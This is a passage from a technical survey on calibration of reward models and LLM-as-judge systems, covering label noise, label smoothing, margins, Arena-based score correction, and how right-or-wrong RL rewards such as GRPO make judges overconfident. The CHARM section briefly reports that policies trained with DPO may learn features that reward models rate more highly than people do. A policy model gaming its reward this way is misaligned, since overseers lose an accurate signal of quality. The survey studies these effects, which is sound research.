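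Bai and colleagues also expected diminishing returns. When they looked only at pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the preference models' accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. But two high-scoring answers also tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should be right less often when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.2, it should be right only 55% of the time. Lower accuracy among high-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that calibration is worse there, though it does make the reward a less reliable guide for the policy. They responded by collecting new comparisons on the latest policies and retraining the preference models about once a week.

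### Noisier labels can lower calibration error

A reward model can look much worse on a benchmark than on held-out pairs from its own dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs and tested the models on RewardBench. For models trained on UltraFeedback, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them swapped.

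With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, depending on the dataset and starting model. Their probabilities moved towards 50%, but most rankings stayed the same.

Label noise explains the shift. If all raters prefer A and 30% of labels are swapped, A wins 70% of the comparisons. If 80% of raters prefer A, the same noise lowers its share to 62%. A model that fits the noisy labels perfectly will never give an answer more than a 70% chance of winning, so it would be underconfident on clean labels from the same dataset. Since training on noisy labels improved calibration on RewardBench, the original model was probably overconfident there. This is consistent with the better calibration found by Bai and colleagues, who tested on data similar to their training data.

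But ECE can overstate the benefit, because a model that gives every pair the same probability can also have a low ECE. Shen and colleagues found that with half the labels swapped, the probabilities collapse to about 50% for every pair. The models trained with 30% noise had not reached that point, since they still ranked answers fairly well, but adding errors to the data is still a crude way to correct overconfidence.

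Shen and colleagues enter each preference pair twice, once in each order, and check how often the answer in the first position is the chosen one. This avoids a mistake that is easy to make because preference datasets list the chosen answer first. A developer might take the model's probability for that answer as its confidence and count the verdict as correct whenever the probability is above 50%. Every bin above 50% would then show perfect accuracy, even for a useless model.

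### Choosing the best of four answers

RewardBench 2 asks for the best of four answers, so a calibration test needs the probability that each answer is the best. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, get it from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings:

P(answer i is best) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all four answers)

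A softmax converts scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 into probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The formula that Thies and colleagues print for reward models divides the raw scores without exponentiating them first. If their calculation did the same, the calibration results would depend on the zero point of each model's scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

They tested the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties subset. They calculated ECE over all four probabilities for each prompt, in ten bins, which gives lower values than the usual calculation on the chosen answer alone. A model that is always 100% certain and right 70% of the time would have an ECE of 0.30 on its chosen answers but 0.15 by this method, because the three rejected answers also count. These values are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.183 from the label-noise experiment.

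Better calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer can't rely on a leaderboard to find the best calibrated model. The correlation was strongest in the Focus category, which tests whether answers stay on topic, and in Safety. It was weakest in Math and in precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers in these two categories are either right or wrong, and that a small error can ruin an answer that otherwise looks good. These correlations do not show that the models are better calibrated on safety than on mathematics.

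Part of the link between accuracy and calibration is mechanical, since fewer errors leave less room for overconfidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a different kind of reward model, which outputs probabilities for a range of quality ratings. On RewardBench, its accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 69.6% for the baseline, and its ECE was 0.106, compared with 0.267. A further tuning method raised accuracy to 90.9% and lowered ECE to 0.052. In the first step, ECE fell by about 60% and the error rate by about 38%, while in the second, both fell by about half. The second step may therefore have made the model more accurate without matching its confidence any better to its accuracy.

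A reward model can be well calibrated on pairs of answers but poorly calibrated on which answer is best. Suppose half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a reward model that gives all three the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. It also gives each answer a one-third chance of being a rater's first choice, but no rater ranks B first. Thies and colleagues prove that, with three or more items, a model can have either kind of calibration without the other.

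They also found this in practice, on small datasets of film and political party rankings. A method that learned each pairwise preference separately was well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when they converted its probabilities into Plackett–Luce scores. A developer who uses a reward model to pick one answer from many should therefore test its calibration on that task, even if its pairwise probabilities are well calibrated.

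### Training on soft labels

A soft label replaces the verdict "A is better" with the probability that A is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) estimates this probability from the votes of several raters or from an AI model's scores. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the label is 0.7, and the loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts 70%, even if the pair appears only once in the data. If the label comes from an AI judge that gives A 95% when only 75% of raters would prefer it, the reward model will learn the judge's overconfidence.

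*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains reward models to reproduce disagreement among raters, using the observed vote shares as labels and squared error instead of log loss. With one vote per pair, however, the label is still 0 or 1, and neither loss limits how far the model widens the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses.

Label smoothing is a cheaper method that needs no extra votes. The developer gives the chosen answer a target of 1 − ε in place of 1, with the same small ε for every pair. The loss then becomes

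−ln σ(d) + ε × d

where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The second term charges the model for every unit of score gap, so the gap no longer grows forever. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, or a probability of 90%.

This is also the average loss when a developer swaps labels at random with probability ε. The 30% noise in Shen and colleagues' experiment was therefore equivalent, on average, to very heavy label smoothing. Smoothing has the same effect without adding false labels to the data. But it applies the same ε to unanimous and narrow preferences, so it can make the model underconfident when raters agree. *GRAM* (2025) uses a form of label smoothing in a reward model that generates its verdict as text. It reports 85.1% accuracy with ε = 0.1, but accuracy does not show whether the probabilities improved.

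The remedy in *Iterative Data Smoothing* is to move the labels towards the model's current predictions after each training epoch. The model still learns the true preference rate for pairs with many comparisons, while a pair with only one comparison has little influence before its label softens. In the three-answer example, this prevents one unlucky vote from sending the third answer's score to infinity. The new labels add no information about raters, so the method can limit overfitting but cannot show how divided people are on a particular pair.

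### Margins make the score gap wider

Some developers want the chosen answer to win by a minimum amount, so they subtract a margin m inside the loss:

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − m)

A fixed margin in the loss can improve the ranking, but it removes the reason to expect calibrated probabilities. For a pair that raters split 70 to 30, a margin of 1 raises the score gap that minimizes the loss from 0.85 to 1.43, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula converts to 81%. A true preference rate of 90% is similarly overestimated as 96%. The developer has to correct the probabilities afterwards or avoid treating the scores as probabilities.

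Adaptive margins train a reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the preference between them is stronger. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) determine relative strength by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the model's current score gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. This requires only relative judgments, which people tend to make more consistently than numerical ratings.

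They tested the idea on the UltraFeedback dataset with DPO, in which the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. The result depended on how they paired the preferences for comparison. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. When they paired preferences at random, which gives strong preferences more weight, accuracy was lower but the model's score gaps correlated better with the true differences in quality. The first version got more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones.

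A developer who wants the size of the gap to be informative may therefore have to accept lower accuracy. Even the better correlation doesn't establish calibration, because doubling every gap would leave the correlation unchanged.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the margin from the model's own confidence, and reports a 13% improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in ranking role-play dialogues. The method requires the widest margins where the model is already most confident, which may help the model rank answers but could also worsen existing overconfidence.

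### Correcting scores with Chatbot Arena ratings

Reward models can also overrate all the answers from a particular policy. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; a different method from ChARM) compared the scores that reward models gave to language models' answers with those language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. The two generally agreed, but some small models received higher rewards than much stronger ones. The overrated models had typically been trained with preference optimization methods such as DPO. This training may teach a policy to produce features that reward models rate more highly than people do.

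The correction compares one overrated model with one reference model. If their Elo ratings imply that the overrated model should win 40% of comparisons, but the reward model gives it an average win probability of 85%, CHARM lowers all of the overrated model's scores by the constant that brings the average down to 40%. It then relabels the pairs using the adjusted scores and trains the reward model on them for one epoch. The experiments used 20,000 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference model and a preference-optimized version of Gemma 2 9B as the overrated one.

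After the correction, a Skywork reward model improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the benchmark's chat questions. Training on the same answers without the correction gave 70.0% overall, so the extra data alone did not produce the gain. The corrected model's win rates also moved closer to the Elo predictions for two language models not used in the correction. Another reward model, which was much less biased at the start, fell slightly from 66.3% to 66.0%.

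A single constant corrects the bias only roughly, because the bias was smallest on mathematics and reasoning and largest on factual questions. In one experiment, Zhu, Tan and colleagues got an RM-Bench average of 71.4% with a single constant and 72.3% with a separate constant for each of six categories.

CHARM calibrates an average win rate, which is a weaker goal than calibrating each probability. Suppose a reward model gives one language model a 95% chance of beating another on half the prompts and a 5% chance on the other half, when the true rates are 70% and 30%. Both averages are 50%, so CHARM would make no correction, even though the reward model is overconfident on every pair. CHARM also gives each relabelled pair a single hard label, so further training could still make the score gaps too large.

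The correction may also overshoot on individual features of style. In the original labels, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones. After the correction, the ratio was 0.61, so the labels favoured answers without them. The Elo ratings show that people liked the overrated model less than the reward model's scores implied, but not whether emojis were the reason.

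## Training a judge with a right-or-wrong reward

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when a reward model predicts the true preference rate. Developers who train an AI judge with reinforcement learning often use a simpler reward: 1 if the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is highest when the judge always gives the verdict more likely to match the label, so the share of its votes for that verdict moves towards 100%, even on a question that splits raters 70 to 30. The effect on the judge's token probabilities is harder to predict. In one controlled experiment on small Qwen3 models, those probabilities were already extreme before this training started.

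### Why the reward favours certainty

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the label comes from one rater chosen at random. The judge picks A with probability q. It is right 70% of the time when it picks A and 30% of the time when it picks B, so

expected reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

A judge that matched the raters by picking A 70% of the time would earn 0.58 on average, while one that always picked A would earn 0.70, the highest possible average. Always picking A would be the best choice even if the raters split 51 to 49 in favor of A.

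The same calculation applies to correctness. Suppose the judge can't tell 100 factual questions apart, and A is the right answer to 70 of them. The judge gets the most reward by always answering A, although its knowledge justifies only 70% confidence in that answer.

Training moves q gradually towards 1. If z is the log-odds of picking A, so that q = σ(z), the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is 0.4q(1 − q). This slope falls from 0.1 at q = 0.5 to 0.004 at q = 0.99, but it stays positive, so q keeps rising ever more slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. They trace the concentration of probability on one outcome to the objective itself and argue that extra exploration only delays it.

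The GRPO algorithm usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward and large groups, this changes the slope to 0.4√(q(1 − q)), which has the same sign as the slope without the division but is ten times as steep at q = 0.99. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division favours overconfident predictions even when the reward is a log score, which would otherwise favour accurate ones.

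If the label is the majority verdict of several raters, the expected reward is q. A judge that always picks A is then calibrated to the labels but, like a reward model trained on majority verdicts, overconfident about which answer an individual rater would pick.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict disagreement among human raters. They compared DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models. Each model estimated the share of raters who would choose a given label. On items that closely divided the raters, the R1 models did better in only 18% of the matched comparisons. Written reasoning improved the chat models' estimates, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. But the result is only indirect evidence about right-or-wrong rewards, because the two groups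 differ in more than the training reward and the smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one.

### How much a reference model holds the judge back

A penalty for moving away from a reference model can stop q from reaching 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The average rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3, so

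odds of picking A = (reference model's odds) × e^(0.4/β)

If the reference model picks A and B equally often, q is the logistic function of 0.4/β. The table shows how often the trained judge picks the more popular answer in this case.

| β | Raters split 60/40 | Raters split 70/30 | Raters split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |
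| 0.05 | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

With β = 0.5, the judge is close to calibrated on the narrow splits and underconfident on the clear one. This depends on the reference model starting at 50%. If the reference model picks A 70% of the time, training with β = 0.5 raises the share to 84%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 99%. Training with any finite β makes a calibrated reference model overconfident on this question, because it multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/β), which is always greater than 1.

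In practice the penalty is often much weaker. At β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used for their policies, it would have no visible effect on q. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that with a small β, a model that can't represent the ideal distribution tends to concentrate on ever fewer correct outputs. A judge could then produce nearly the same reasoning on every run, in which case a vote share over ten runs would provide little more information than one run.

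### The effect depends on the readout

The derivation describes how often the judge gives each verdict, which is what vote share measures. If the judge answers without reasoning, the token probability is the same quantity, so it should also become more extreme. If the judge reasons first, q is an average over many possible pieces of reasoning. The token for the verdict given can then have a probability of 99.9% in every run, even if 70% of the runs end in one verdict and 30% in the other.

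*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence score the judge writes. The reward therefore favours neither higher nor lower scores. Training may still change stated confidence as a side effect, but the reward does not keep it accurate.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a right-or-wrong reward will cause overconfidence, because the reward targets accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule. This prediction is sound for vote share but needs a separate test for the other readouts. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes more cautiously that calibration does not emerge from a correctness reward and that developers have to train for it. Methods such as RLCR and DCPO do this by adding a reward for accurate confidence.

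### A comparison on Qwen3 models

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models either to answer multiple-choice questions about common sense, using 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, or to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using 500 from OpenAI Moderation. They then tested whether the results carried over to OpenBookQA and XSTest.

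Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to output the correct option immediately, using the log loss on that one token. In GRPO, the model made 32 attempts at each question, writing up to 256 tokens per attempt, including its reasoning. It received a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Confidence was the token probability of the final verdict.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE). "Base" means the Qwen3 model before this fine-tuning.

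| Test set | Size | Base | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA | 4B | 88.4%, 0.107 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 92.8%, 0.067 |
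| OpenBookQA | 8B | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 |
| XSTest | 4B | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
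| XSTest | 8B | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

GRPO was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average, but supervised fine-tuning had the lower ECE in all twelve. One would expect this from the two objectives, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, which is a proper scoring rule.

GRPO also lowered ECE compared with the base model in every row. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to higher accuracy, because nearly all the confidence values stayed close to 1. The averages support this explanation. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.0%, and ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.133, close to the GRPO models' average error rate of 14.0%, as expected when confidence is almost always near 1. For the smallest model on XSTest, ECE and the error rate are both 20.2%.

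So GRPO neither created nor removed the overconfidence in this experiment. The base models had already been through post-training, and the experiment can't show whether earlier reinforcement learning made them so confident. A different Qwen3 experiment, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), started with lower average confidence, and GRPO with a correctness reward raised it from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition mathematics.

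The GRPO models reasoned before answering and the models trained with supervised fine-tuning did not, so the reward is not the only difference between them. Reasoning can concentrate a judge's verdict distribution even without further training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Some of the calibration advantage of supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from answering without reasoning first.

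A developer could avoid this sharpening by reading the judge's token probabilities without having it reason first, but the effect on accuracy varies by model. In the same test, Wang and colleagues used the average of the distribution as the verdict, both with and without reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 74.2% to 68.6%.

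### Where the certainty comes from

Yaldiz and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why GRPO left the token probabilities so extreme. In the first, they sampled 64 outputs per question from the base models and counted how many had a verdict token with a probability above 0.99.

| Training set | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

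Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO could not improve calibration here because almost no outputs had moderate confidence to reinforce. That scarcity is an obstacle for any reward that depends on the token probability, but the right-or-wrong reward is also part of the explanation. It gives a correct verdict a 1 whether the judge's confidence is 70% or 99.9%, so it would not favour moderate confidence even if many samples had it.

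The 64 outputs may have disagreed despite their high token probabilities. If 45 ended in A and 19 in B, each with a token probability of 99.9%, the vote share for A would be only 70%. Repeated runs could therefore give a developer useful information even when a judge's token probabilities are all close to 1.

In the other experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item in the same dataset that led to a different verdict. For example, a harmless message about cooking might be paired with reasoning about a violent threat in another message. If the verdict token's probability reflected the model's own assessment of the message, this mismatch should have lowered it.

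The verdict changed to match the inserted reasoning in 92% to 99% of cases on CommonsenseQA and 92% to 100% on OpenAI Moderation, depending on model size, and the new verdict's probability was again very close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the verdict token copies the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, not how likely the verdict is to be right.

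*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger model. A gpt-oss-120b judge wrote its reasoning and then chose one of four verdicts on whether the evidence supported a claim. The judge gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses. In 57 of them, the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting, but the judge declared the claim supported or refuted, and "conflicting" was never among its twenty most probable tokens.

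Yet a token probability of almost 100% did not mean that the verdict was stable. When the same model ran on different servers with the same prompts, 62 of the 279 verdicts changed. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

After giving a one-sided verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence, a judge can still identify the conflict when a user asks about it directly. *Cherry-pick Override* tested this by asking in a new conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted evidence for both sides in 29 of 44 such cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The models could therefore recognize the conflict, but the test can't show whether they did so while reaching their original verdicts.

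### A separate loss for the verdict token

Yaldiz and colleagues' fix trains the reasoning with GRPO and the verdict token with a separate loss. This loss raises the probability of a correct verdict towards 100%. When the verdict is wrong, it moves all the options towards equal probability, such as 50% each for "safe" and "unsafe" or 20% each for five answer choices. It doesn't push a wrong verdict below that level because another option could then become the most probable, and the verdict would contradict the reasoning.

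This separate loss reduces overconfidence, but even a model that minimized it perfectly would remain overconfident, particularly on two-option tasks like most pairwise judging. Suppose the model cannot tell apart a group of verdicts, 70% of which are right. With two options, the average target for the chosen verdict is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that probability. With five options, the average target is 0.76.

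The results averaged over the three model sizes are below, again with accuracy followed by ECE.

| Test set | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with separate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3%, 0.074 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 78.4%, 0.131 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.9%, 0.046 | 91.1%, 0.077 | 92.5%, 0.030 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 86.5%, 0.042 | 88.5%, 0.113 | 88.9%, 0.076 |
| XSTest | 83.0%, 0.090 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 85.4%, 0.103 |

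The separate loss lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons with ordinary GRPO, and average accuracy hardly changed. The main drawback was on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning still had a lower ECE than the separate loss in nine of the twelve cases. The separate loss therefore makes most sense for a developer who wants the accuracy that reasoning brings and needs a usable token probability from a single run.

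Lowering ECE alone may not require changing the training. Yaldiz and colleagues also corrected the ordinary GRPO models' probabilities after training with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to observed accuracy. On OpenAI Moderation, this lowered the average ECE to 0.046, compared with 0.076 for the separate loss alone. Using both gave 0.033. But when nearly all the original probabilities are close to 1, this correction may do little more than replace them with the judge's average accuracy, which lowers ECE without making the probabilities informative.

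### How far the results apply to other judges

All four of Yaldiz and colleagues' test sets have short questions with a fixed list of options. A judge that compares two long answers may write less decisive reasoning, and its labels may come from raters who disagree. The models were small and from one family. The researchers also used the test set to choose the best checkpoint for each method, which makes the reported results somewhat optimistic. The J1 judges are closer to ordinary use, and their calibration was broadly similar to that of prompted models.

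Yaldiz and colleagues expect the overconfidence to appear in other models too. They argue that a judge that reasons before giving a verdict will copy the conclusion of its reasoning, and that even if a verdict token started out calibrated at 70%, its probability would rise each time the verdict earned a reward. The gpt-oss-120b results support the argument about copying, but Yaldiz and colleagues did not test a model that started out calibrated, so the effect of reinforcement learning on such a judge remains unknown from their results.

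The results also do not carry over to every measure of confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They measured how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, averaged over each whole solution. The resulting score can be used to rank solutions, but it isn't a probability of being right, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated.

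This measure separated right solutions from wrong ones better for the GRPO model than for the supervised model. Keeping only the most confident 10% of the GRPO model's sampled solutions raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the supervised model, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. A right-or-wrong reward can thus leave useful information in the reasoning even if the probability of the final token contains almost none.

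The result also depended on when confidence was measured. Before starting a solution, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it later failed than on those it solved. Its confidence at that point predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.320, compared with 0.594 for the original model. A developer who used this early score to decide which cases needed a human check would tend to choose the wrong ones.

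## RL-trained judges compared with the same models before training

Radharapu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a right-or-wrong reward changes a judge's calibration. They measured two Llama models and a Qwen model as ordinary prompted judges, then measured the J1 judges trained from them with reinforcement learning. The effects varied. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge became more overconfident on most tests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge's vote share became better calibrated, mainly because the judge was right more often. The Qwen judge's stated confidence hardly changed.

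All three models had already been through chat training, which Nakkiran and colleagues found often leaves models overconfident. The test therefore measures the effect of one more round of training and can't show how much miscalibration the earlier rounds caused.

### How J1 trains a judge

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,000 training pairs built without collecting human votes. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a language model changed the request slightly and answered the changed version, and that answer became the rejected one. In one example, the original prompt describes three objects in an impossible order and the changed prompt describes a possible order, so the answer "possible" is right only for the changed prompt. The other 5,000 pairs come from competition mathematics, where the rejected solution has a wrong result.

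The judge reads the prompt and both answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It receives a binary reward based on whether the verdict is correct. GRPO compares five attempts at each prompt, and each training batch contains every pair in both orders. Some J1 judges, including the Qwen judge tested here, score each answer from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict. They receive a reward of 1 if they give the better answer the higher score.

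The synthetic pairs contain no disagreement among raters, so a J1 judge is never trained on a question where 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was also weak or absent, with β set to 0.01 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Whitehouse and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output that might have kept the verdicts more spread out. It lowered the smaller judge's accuracy on all five test sets, by 0.7 to 5.9 percentage points, and made its reasoning longer and more repetitive.

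The main recipe raised accuracy on the correctness part of PPE from 54.7% to 59.2% for the small Llama judge, from 65.7% to 72.9% for the large Llama judge, and from 66.5% to 74.6% for the Qwen judge.

### Calibration before and after training

Each cell in the table gives the ECE of the prompted judge, then that of its J1 counterpart.

| Test set | Readout | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
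| PPE, correctness | Stated confidence | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.108 → 0.105 |
| PPE, correctness | Vote share | 0.170 → 0.260 | 0.208 → 0.144 | 0.145 → 0.130 |
| PPE, preference | Stated confidence | 0.166 → 0.188 | 0.121 → 0.120 | 0.194 → 0.195 |
| PPE, preference | Vote share | 0.155 → 0.311 | 0.226 → 0.200 | 0.083 → 0.071 |
| JudgeBench | Stated confidence | 0.188 → 0.263 | 0.145 → 0.155 | 0.107 → 0.113 |
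| JudgeBench | Vote share | 0.193 → 0.259 | 0.243 → 0.204 | 0.276 → 0.124 |
| RewardBench | Stated confidence | 0.038 → 0.007 | 0.045 → 0.078 | 0.027 → 0.043 |
| RewardBench | Vote share | 0.071 → 0.078 | 0.052 → 0.033 | 0.035 → 0.251 |

The vote shares come from ten runs at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Radharapu and colleagues also calculated a version based on the majority verdict. The vote-share figures for these judges in earlier sections use that version. The majority-verdict version changed in the same direction in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the change in the twelfth was tiny.

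After training, vote share was worse calibrated on all four test sets for the small Llama judge and better calibrated on all four for the large one. Reliability diagrams for JudgeBench show that, both before and after training, stated confidence was generally too high, while vote share was too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judge.

For an overconfident judge, accuracy plus ECE is a rough estimate of average confidence. The table gives this estimate for the Llama judges on the correctness part of PPE, using the accuracy that Radharapu and colleagues measured in the stated-confidence runs.

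| Judge | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Average vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56% → 60% | 73% → 82% | 73% → 86% |
| Llama 70B | 65% → 73% | 79% → 80% | 86% → 87% |

The large judge was about as confident after training as before, and its accuracy moved closer to its confidence. The small judge's average vote share rose by about 13 points while its accuracy rose by 4. On JudgeBench, its accuracy was 54.9% both before and after training, so the increase in its stated confidence there was entirely overconfidence.

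The small J1 judge looked almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench because its stated confidence, which was nearly the same on all three benchmarks, happened to be close to its accuracy there. By the same estimate, its stated confidence averaged about 79% on the preference part of PPE (61% accuracy), 81% on JudgeBench (55% accuracy) and 85% on RewardBench (84% accuracy).

A right-or-wrong reward should push vote share towards 100% on the training prompts. The small judge's result on new prompts fits that prediction, but the large judge's does not, even though the large judge had no penalty holding it back. The test can't show whether size is the reason, because it covered only three models, which also differed in penalty and output format.

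Vote share can also overstate how stable a verdict is, because ten runs with the answers in the same order can't show whether swapping them would change the verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed the small J1 judge's verdict on 36.8% of PPE correctness pairs, down from 44.1% before training. Splitting the runs between the two orders would lower the vote share on these pairs, which would help correct a judge's overconfidence.

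### A puzzle in the Qwen results

In the stated-confidence runs, the J1 Qwen judge was right on 95.2% of the mathematics pairs in PPE, but its majority vote share had an ECE of 0.237 on those pairs. Because fewer than 5% of verdicts were wrong, most of that error must come from underconfidence.

Underconfidence can't account for it either, if the voting runs were equally accurate. When a judge is right in 95% of single runs, the right answer gets 95% of the votes on average. The majority's share must then average at least 95%, so the judge can be underconfident by at most 5 points. Either the voting runs were much less accurate, or many of them produced no usable vote. A run might produce no vote if the judge's two scores tie or its reasoning stops before it gives them.

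The prompted Qwen judge shows the same pattern, with 95.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.290. Its apparent underconfidence may therefore come partly from how the votes were counted. If so, fewer failed runs after training could explain the improvement in ECE on JudgeBench from 0.276 to 0.124, and more failed runs could explain the sharp deterioration on RewardBench.

J1 training made almost no difference to the Qwen judge's accuracy or stated confidence on PPE correctness. Averaged over the benchmark's five parts, accuracy was 77.7% with prompting alone and 77.5% after training, although Whitehouse and colleagues had measured a clear gain with their own prompts.

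### Reading confidence from hidden states

Radharapu and colleagues also estimated confidence with a linear probe. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe takes the last token's hidden state, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimated probability that the verdict is right.

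The researchers fitted the weights to 4,000 labelled verdicts, half from each part of PPE, using the Brier score as the loss, and left the judge unchanged. Middle layers worked best, such as layer 16 in the small Llama model and layer 32 in the large one. The researchers also prompted the judge to express any doubt in its reasoning, so the hidden state could reflect hedging in the text as well as anything the judge did not write down.

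The table shows the probe's ECE on prompted and J1 judges.

| Test set | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.075 → 0.069 | 0.025 → 0.018 | 0.028 → 0.039 |
| PPE, preference | 0.093 → 0.066 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.077 → 0.072 |
| JudgeBench | 0.119 → 0.135 | 0.077 → 0.074 | 0.059 → 0.048 |
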